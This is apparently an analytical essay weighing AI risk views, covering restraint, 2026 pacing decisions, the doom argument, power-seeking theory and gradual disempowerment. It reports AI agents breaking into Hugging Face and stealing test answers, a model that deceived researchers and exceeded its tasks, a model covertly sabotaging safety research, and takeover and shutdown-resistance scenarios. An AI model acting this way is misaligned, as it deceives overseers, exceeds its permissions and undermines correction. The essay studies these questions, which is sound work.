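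Beliefs can also lead people to organize, which Jedlička calls mobilization. Karl Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists. His followers used the prediction to organize workers, and his opponents organized against them. Jedlička imagines a similar split over AI. "AI-loyalists" would include employees of AI companies and others whose income depends on the industry, while "anti-AI radicals" would come from people who had lost work or independence. He notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively than earlier victims of automation. In 2023, for instance, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules to protect its members from AI. This is the clearest case in his paper of feedback that resists, although the loyalists would also organize and would have more money.

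Lock-in could affect AI through what Jedlička calls "foundational imprints", early decisions that leave lasting traces in later systems. These decisions include what data to train a model on, what rules to train it to follow, and whether to release it for anyone to download. Some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, which is consistent with Chinese content rules. Such choices mean that history could take more than one path, but lock-in makes a bad path hard to leave. That supports Kulveit and colleagues at least as much as it counts against them, since they fear a change that people cannot reverse.

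Jedlička also expects different political systems to respond to AI differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, so it may absorb job losses more easily. The Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what people hear about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that disempowerment would happen everywhere at the same pace, but competition may force the slower countries to follow, and governments with the power to restrain AI companies can also use it against protesters.

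The last mechanisms, attachment and reactance, are psychological. Attachment is the lasting emotional bond that people, especially children, form with those who care for them. In a 2026 experiment that Jedlička cites, Nozawa and colleagues found that children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and that the robots gave them a sense of security while they were separated from their mothers. Jedlička concedes that there is no conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces human relationships in the long run. Reactance, the motivation to win back a valued freedom that seems threatened, works in the other direction, so a controlling AI caregiver might provoke rebellion. But people have to notice the threat first, so reactance is a better reason to expect revolt against an AI system that gives orders than against one that gives good advice. Handing over decisions to good advisers is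 one way people could gradually lose influence.

### Two singularities

Writers on AI often use "technological singularity" for a threshold, such as the arrival of AGI or an explosive round of self-improvement, after which society changes profoundly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in how society behaves that people bring about because they expect the technological singularity, whether or not it ever comes. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and delays do not qualify.

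Society can therefore respond to a technology before it arrives. People hear that a decisive threshold is near and organize around that expectation, and their actions affect whether anyone reaches it. Frightened governments may stop the research and so make the prediction false, but it may still come true if those in power ignore the warnings. Jedlička adds that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

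The distinction is useful because it keeps forecasters from assuming that society will stay the same until advanced AI arrives. The threshold is vague, however, because many laws redirect AI development a little, and Jedlička doesn't say how much redirection counts as a social singularity. Two people could agree about every protest and law of 2026 and still disagree about whether the social singularity had begun.

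### Whether resistance would still have force

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and his co-authors seem to have answered Jedlička yet, but the disempowerment paper supports a reply. Kulveit and colleagues could say that resistance is missing from the later stages of their scenario because AI has by then replaced the labor and thought that gave people leverage. They also consider revolt, and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus could contain it. Jedlička knows this but objects that they treat conflict only in passing. Still, they propose some ways to slow or avert the process, which would make little sense if they thought it inevitable. Their scenario may be better read as a warning about where present incentives lead if nobody changes them. If the warning worked, the scenario would be a self-defeating prediction of the kind Jedlička describes.

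Jedlička's historical evidence is weaker than it first appears. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. Both revolts show, as he argues, that disruptive technology provokes organized resistance, but he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime in 1812, and both industries eventually mechanized, although the revolts may have delayed this in places. Workers later won a larger share of the benefits through unions and votes. They had bargaining power because factories could not run without them, an advantage that AI may remove.

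A toy model shows how both sides could be partly right. Let x be the share of essential work that AI does. Suppose commercial pressure raises x at a rate of ax, because each success encourages more use, and resistance lowers it at a rate of bx(1 − x), because people's anger grows with the work they have lost (x) and their leverage depends on the work they still do (1 − x). Resistance is stronger only while x is below 1 − a/b, which is one half if b is twice a. Workers who organize before AI reaches that share can push it back, but after that their resistance can no longer stop it from growing.

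In the model, labor is the only source of leverage, which is too pessimistic. People without jobs can still vote, refuse to buy things, block construction or sabotage machines. Jedlička also mentions attempts to poison companies' training data, which do not require a job. Soldiers and police have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but automated forces might not refuse. So losing the leverage of labor probably weakens resistance a great deal without ending it, and the timing of resistance may matter more than how strongly people feel.

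### Whether a branching theory predicts anything

Jedlička thinks AI could lead to backlash, revolution, repression, a halt in research or an AI takeover. He even allows that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. A theory that allows all these outcomes risks fitting whatever happens. He partly accepts this objection. He says his framework expands the range of scenarios rather than offering a complete predictive model, and he leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism becomes decisive.

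The theory still makes some predictions. If AI displaces a large share of workers, organized opposition should grow well before the process is complete, and countries with different institutions should respond differently. A decade of mass displacement with little opposition anywhere would be strong evidence against the theory. But the theory cannot yet be used to estimate how likely opposition is to succeed, and the risk depends heavily on this. Even if resistance is almost certain to appear, it could lower the risk only slightly.

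### What social shaping means for the rival views

The social shaping argument is most damaging to Mechanize's claim that the future of AI is already written. If groups influence what engineers build, companies could put more effort into AI that assists workers and less into AI that replaces them, at least where the difference in profit is small. The argument is less damaging to accelerationists who simply think that progress is good. But they cannot assume that the benefits will spread by themselves, since the most powerful groups may shape the technology to suit their own interests.

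For the doom view, the thesis makes a halt easier to imagine, because the race then depends on decisions that people could make differently. It does little to answer the fear of what superhuman AI would do once built. Jedlička himself does not rule out that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public debate. The thesis is a bigger challenge for believers in gradual disempowerment, who must explain why people who can see their influence shrinking would fail to stop it. Labor's loss of leverage is a partial answer, but nobody has supplied the details about timing that it needs.

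This case gives the most support to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, since they already expect institutions to have many chances to intervene. But institutions may intervene badly. Australians, for example, chose their own railway gauges and still live with the problems that caused. Some harms also become visible only after people have built their lives around the cause, as Jedlička says of fossil fuels and climate change, so even a technology that spreads slowly can become entrenched before anyone objects.

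Critics who prioritize present harms have long said that communities can refuse a technology. The history of the bicycle partly supports them, because designers responded to people who found the high-wheeler dangerous. But those people were potential customers. A company that sells a hiring program has much less reason to listen to the people the program rejects, because they are usually not its customers.

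## Whether AI development can be slowed or steered

On the determinist view, technology follows its own course, so attempts to hold back a useful invention should eventually fail, while on the social shaping view, societies shape technology, so some of them should be able to do without such an invention for a long time. Past attempts at restraint can help test these expectations by showing how large an advantage people gave up, whether others could detect a breach, and how long the restraint lasted.

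### Four cases of restraint

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned cloning human babies, and almost thirty years later nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child. The technique at first took 277 attempts to produce one lamb, but Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Fear of getting caught doesn't explain much either, because a cloned baby would be easy to hide. The case fits the view of Mechanize's founders that the benefits of cloning come too slowly for anyone to compete over it.

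Biological weapons are a harder test, since military planners expected them to work. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and the United States has kept to that decision for more than half a century. It already had nuclear weapons and had little interest in showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but probably never stopped its own work, and it secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how big the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

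Concorde, a supersonic airliner, crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time, but it was expensive to fly because it burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. Its sonic boom also made it unpopular. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see whether people would get used to the noise, and about a quarter of residents said they could never get used to it. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. The boom made violations of the ban easy to detect. The ban stood for half a century, until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. Even without it, high costs would probably have kept most of these aircraft on the ground.

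Countries have made opposite choices about nuclear power. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, then voted in 1978, by 50.5 percent to 49.5, never to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, while neighboring France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Everyone can see whether a reactor is running, but a country can give up nuclear power even if its neighbors don't, since it can burn coal or import electricity. Such restraint affects where reactors operate more than whether the world has them. It also lasts only as long as voters want it to. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and their parliament later reversed the policy.

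Visibility matters because a cheater's expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught. In the simple model of competition between adopters and refusers, a penalty c stops a technology from spreading only if it is larger than the advantage s. If others detect a breach with probability q, the expected penalty is qc, so restraint holds while qc is greater than s. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all breaches. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet planners could assume that q was close to zero.

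No country in these four cases gave up a decisive advantage for long while a rival was using it, so determinists can accept all of them. But people often learn how large an advantage was only afterwards. The Soviet program was enormous, and it is hard to see what the Soviet Union gained from it. AI is a difficult case because many governments and companies expect a very large advantage from it, and only part of the work is visible. Better training methods are easier to hide than large data centers.

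### What changed in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down. By "pacing" he meant that companies should keep training models but take longer to make each one safe. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He wanted to act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

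Amodei followed this in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement.

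The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how long this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he suspects that the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research, which makes up most of the work that leads to better models, continues in the meantime.

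Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If the company kept doing this while AI was accelerating its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

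Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Both also depend on the assumption that AI will soon speed up AI research dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that assumption, and would think six weeks matters little, because they expect adoption to take decades. Still, under the assumptions that make a slowdown seem urgent, these measures gain far less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

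In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This may matter more than the delay, because it redirects the company's work, while the delay only slows it a little.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company with a lead of a few months can give up six weeks and stay ahead. This is consistent with Dafoe's theory of competition, under which people have more freedom where rivals are not pressing them. A company that held back for longer than its lead would be much better evidence against determinism.

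OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help, so the company probably lost some sales by withholding it. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so the decision delayed an upgrade by only about a month. It is better evidence that a company will hold back a particular model than that it will slow down overall.

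The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, mostly affected procedure and contains no provision for slowing AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". On December 3 the companies and the administration's task force set deadlines for four of its goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

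Auditors could still make breaches easier to detect, which would be necessary for a later agreement on the pace of development. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent auditor might have caught this, but that would have helped only if the company had been required to act on the auditor's findings.

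Even talking about a joint slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down, which they said would make the subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the suit relies largely on the events of September 12, when Amodei published an essay and the heads of the other companies publicly welcomed it. Public agreement with an essay is not a contract to slow down, and no court has yet found that the companies made one. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

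So far the suit has affected only the procedure companies can use to cooperate, though it could discourage them from trying. It also complicates the claim that competition forces everyone to race. Antitrust law is designed to keep companies competing, and a government could make an exception for safety, as Amodei has asked. Some of the pressure to race within the United States therefore comes from law, which legislators can change, though an American exemption would not reduce pressure from abroad.

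Voters imposed another kind of restraint on November 3, when they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire reported the results in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, citing CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents there and elsewhere worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The votes resemble the local refusal that DAIR defends, and they will mainly change where companies build, much as Austria's vote did with reactors. If enough places refuse, the shortage of sites could slow the whole industry, but companies can look to other states and countries.

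### What each camp would do

Believers in the doom view want an international halt. They assume that nobody will soon know how to make superintelligence safe, and that governments could stop the race if they agreed to. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries probably need a deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also wants the industry to stop, and criticizes Amodei for offering a slight slowdown instead. He compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

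The secret Soviet program is a powerful argument against this plan, because one side disarmed while the other cheated. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. As a fallback, Lifland proposes that if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the United States should resume work as slowly as it can without losing. Supporters of a halt can reply that inspectors could spot a huge data center more easily than a laboratory growing anthrax. This is a good reply as long as the most advanced models need so much hardware, but researchers keep finding ways to do the same with less, so a treaty that only counted chips would get weaker every year. The United States and China are also a long way from a treaty, though Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline between them for reporting incidents.

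Accelerationists want companies to build without hindrance. This makes sense if the risk is very small or if delay would not reduce it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a year's delay would let 10 million people die because cures arrive late, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800 (10 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who puts the total risk at 10 percent could easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve that, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 could not, because the total risk would be smaller than the required reduction.

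The best accelerationist answer is that delay could make things worse by letting less careful developers catch up. This is a serious objection to one company stopping alone for a long time, but a weaker objection to a rule that binds every company. Rao (2026) makes an accelerationist argument for caution in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, using the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives this some support, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against the technology and contributed to years of delay.

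For people who fear gradual disempowerment, the natural response is to steer AI development through institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence humans still have, limiting how much AI systems can gain, and strengthening democratic control. Amodei worries about different threats but also relies on steering. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in companies. He also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, even if a company plans to use it only internally. Both proposals depend on institutions acting in time and on their choices making a large difference. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

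Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Careful engineering may control today's models and still fail with superintelligence. Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will make rivals safer, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and that being ahead speeds up the field. He replies that other companies do copy safety practices that help Anthropic recruit, and that researchers can learn plenty from current models. That supports the claim that pacing reduces risk, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk would be very small. Lifland thinks that a year or two is not nearly enough to find out how to align superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues want to use institutions that they expect to become weaker, so their remedies probably have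 to come early.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience (preparing society to withstand and recover from harm) over nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands). In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also call on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge spreads, and that it concentrates power in a few companies whose failures then affect everyone. Resilience measures such as better defenses against hacking are useful whoever the attacker is, and Narayanan and Kapoor have endorsed such policies jointly with some of their rivals. They assume that harm will arrive slowly enough, and in small enough pieces, for people to learn from it.

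If the doom view is right, resilience is a poor answer, because people cannot recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic measures built around superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This objection is stronger against some measures than others. If the danger never came, a permanent licensing system that leaves three companies in control of AI would do great harm to society, while a 60-day wait before a company uses a new model in its own research would do much less.

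## Who or what acts: AI systems, markets or institutions

Threat models differ in where they place agency, the capacity to pursue aims and change the world to fit them. Anyone who wants to slow or steer AI has to know whose behavior to change. A treaty can bind governments and a court can fine a company, but neither has much effect on an AI system that doesn't follow its developers' instructions, or on gradual changes that nobody intended.

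### The doom argument step by step

In the doom view, the AI system itself acts. Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates them as follows: (1) powerful AI agents will be feasible by 2070; (2) people will have strong reasons to build them; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

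MIRI makes a similar argument. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon, according to MIRI's *The Problem*.

MIRI argues that an AI system useful for long, complicated projects has to keep working towards the result when its plans go wrong, and it considers this persistence essentially the same as having a goal. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plans whenever the opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. Stockfish needs no feelings or desires to do this. MIRI assumes that any AI able to manage long projects in the real world will behave the same way.

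But persistence within a task is different from a goal that outlasts the task. An agent might work on a piece of software for a week and then drop it as soon as the user ends the session. Thorstad notes that many arguments in this literature assume that AI systems are well described as having and maximizing goals, which may not be obvious.

The next premise is that training gives the system goals its makers did not choose. Engineers adjust a modern AI model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals could produce the same outputs. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

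Researchers have seen small versions of this. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, they rewarded an agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, so where there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The researchers had rewarded the wrong thing in the first experiment, but in the second the reward was sensible and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

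Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. The doom argument needs a system that cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept the ruin of humanity in pursuit of its goals. He points out that many of the known examples of misalignment involve very simple systems, and that language models understand morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

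That answer is weak evidence, because it shows what the model has learned about morality but little about how it would act. MIRI had already pointed out that an AI system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why stealing test answers is wrong. Still, cheating on a test is far less serious than being willing to sacrifice humanity, and nobody has shown that training errors become that severe.

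### Why a machine might want power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Just as money helps with most human projects, resources and influence would help an AI system pursue almost any goal. The system is also unlikely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so it would have a reason to resist both, even without any instinct for survival.

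Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The doom argument depends on the third and strongest claim, but most of the usual evidence supports only the first.

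Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing in 2021. In their model an agent moves between states that carry rewards, and the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of the state, V* is the total reward an agent can collect from there by acting optimally, and γ is the weight it gives to later rewards. E averages over the rewards the agent might have. So a state gives an agent a lot of power if the agent can do well from there whatever its goal. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

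This matters for switching an AI off. For example, suppose a patient agent can move to an "off" state or to any of three others, and then stays in the state it chose. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent accepts being switched off in those cases and goes to another state in the other 18.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off state with, say, nine harmless states. The agent can move between them but never leave, and it does nothing there except count sheep. Dreamland now has nine of the 12 states, so the highest reward falls there in three-quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would end up there, and the danger would be easy to remove. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that the nine states are much alike and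 treat them as one, but in that case counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do. The theorem also gives every shuffling equal weight, whereas companies train their models towards particular kinds of behavior.

MIRI's case does not depend on the theorem, because it also gives more concrete reasons for conflict: people depend on land, energy and food that a superintelligence could use for something else, and they might build a rival to it. Economists have a standard reason to expect trade instead. Under comparative advantage, even if one side is better at everything, both gain when the stronger side concentrates on the work where its advantage is largest and the weaker side on the work where its disadvantage is smallest. MIRI replies that this breaks down when the stronger side gains more by taking than by trading, and that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had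 cars. The reply is correct, because the theory compares trade only with no trade, not with taking by force. But the AI would gain more by force only if it could overpower people with little effort or risk.

### Intelligence and power

MIRI thinks a superintelligence could defeat humanity. At a minimum, it imagines a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and do about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI calls this 200 years of scientific progress, but concedes that experiments take time. It expects a superintelligence to avoid much of this delay through careful planning, simulations and very small machines that run quick experiments. It then expects the AI to win for the same reason that a modern army would defeat a medieval one.

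Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, object that intelligence is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have so much power because of their tools rather than their raw intelligence. A hunter 20,000 years ago had much the same brain as an engineer today but could not have built a dam. An AI model may understand power stations perfectly and still control none of them until somebody connects it or it breaks in. People can also use AI to strengthen their own defenses.

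MIRI answers that companies will make the connection themselves, because an AI buried underground with no network would be safe but useless, and people are building AI to change the world. The July 2026 break-in gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had granted them, so an AI can turn intelligence into power without permission. But they gained little power, and it did not keep them beyond human control. The distinction between intelligence and power is a good reason to doubt that a very intelligent system would automatically be unstoppable, but it is less reassuring about a system that already runs companies, laboratories and weapons.

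The argument for an AI takeover also depends on how far AI surpasses people. One reader objected in a comment on *The problem*, the LessWrong version of MIRI's essay, that this argument becomes much more complicated if AI stays at roughly human level for several years. People could use such systems to study and guard against the next ones, although MIRI thinks it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for that work.

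OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research. This is evidence that a model can depart from its task in a consistent way that its makers did not intend, without telling them. It supports at least a weak form of the premise about unchosen goals, but it is not evidence that the model wanted power or had an aim that lasted beyond the task.

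### How journal articles describe AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied who or what academic authors describe as acting when they write about existential risk. On September 27, 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals, for articles on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, human extinction, or uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each article.

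They found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with humans, for example through the Turing test or victories at chess and Go. A considerable proportion also tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Almost none discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that AI development needs. AI appears as an independent agent that simply keeps improving. One exception is an earlier paper by Thorstad on physical and economic limits to growth in AI. Another, by D. Leggett, compares runaway AI with corporations that already pursue a return on capital regardless of the effect on people.

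This criticism applies strongly to much of the journal literature, but less to the doom argument. MIRI says explicitly that an AI system does not need humanlike desires to be dangerous, and the example of Stockfish hardly relies on a humanlike definition of intelligence. The neglect of chips and politics is more damaging, because they affect whether anyone can build such a system and who could stop it.

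The review also has limits. It covers nothing after September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that indexed journals leave out some of the field's views. Much of the argument happens in books, blogs and reports such as Carlsmith's. Bareis and colleagues use words like "many" to describe how common a habit is, so it is hard to tell whether they mean 30 papers or 60. They are also openly critical of the subject, calling these futures "wishful worries" and some authors' confidence almost messianic. They credit Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking, although he is one of its best-known opponents.

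### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control even if no AI is hostile. They think institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but mostly because institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and spread ideas. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because every modern society has had it.

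Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI may be able to replace people in nearly all mental work, including any new jobs they might move to. A company can copy an AI worker but not an experienced employee, and rivals that insist on checking every decision will be slower. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look promising.

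A made-up example shows how this could change a government's incentives. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and the state taxes both at 30 percent. It collects 18 from wages and 12 from profits, or 30 in all. AI then triples output to 300, but wages fall to 15 while the profits of AI firms and their owners rise to 285. The state now collects 90, but only 4.5 of that comes from wages, so workers' share of tax revenue has fallen from 60 percent to 5 percent.

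Suppose that before the change, spending 1.5 on schools and clinics raised wages by a tenth, or 6. The state got 1.8 back in tax, so the spending paid for itself. After the change, the same one-tenth rise adds only 1.5 to wages, and the state gets back 0.45. If the finance minister instead spends the 1.5 on power stations for data centers, and AI profits rise by 2 percent, the state gets back 1.71.

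Protest loses force too. A month-long general strike used to cost the state a twelfth of its annual revenue, because companies could not operate without workers. Once AI does the work, the same strike costs about 0.4 out of annual revenue of 90. The state could still choose to pay every household what it used to earn, 60 in total, and have 30 left, as much as its entire old budget. But households would then depend on a state that hardly depended on them.

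Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago, point to oil states, which tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is very democratic despite its oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its people to work. Pensioners are a stronger counterexample, because rich countries spend heavily on people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and partly because most people think it right. Institutions can evidently serve people they do not need as workers. But pensioners are a minority in societies that depend on everyone else's labor, so their treatment does not show what would happen if almost nobody's labor were needed.

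Culture also depends on the survival of the people who hold it. An ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit weakens if AI systems can create, spread and consume ideas by themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

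Kulveit and colleagues argue that the remedy people usually hope for, a healthy institution correcting a failing one, often moves the problem elsewhere. If the state redistributes AI wealth, it protects people from the economy but gains economic power over them. If it regulates AI-made culture, it gains influence over what citizens believe. Giving voters more control over the state helps only while the culture that shapes their opinions is healthy. Meanwhile, companies can use their new wealth to lobby governments and advertise to voters, which makes the next round of automation easier.

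"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but decide very little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot obtain basic necessities. The absolute form could happen if AI firms outbid people for land and energy. It is a large step beyond the relative form, because a state with large revenues could feed everybody with a small share of them. People would starve only if whoever controlled the revenue stopped caring about them or lost control of it too.

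Jedlička objects that the people in this account hardly fight back. Another objection is that humans would still own the AI firms. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that today's owners could lose power too, but the entrepreneurs were also human. The argument therefore holds only if AI systems make the important decisions in practice or acquire property of their own.

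### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility that a single superintelligent AI system will abruptly cause a catastrophe that reaches almost every part of society at once and kills humanity or permanently cripples it. Accumulative risk comes from many AI systems causing smaller disruptions in particular sectors. These disruptions make one another worse and weaken society over time, despite possible partial recoveries, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

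Her main example is the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040 and named after the harms that build up in it, from manipulation to rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals can break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

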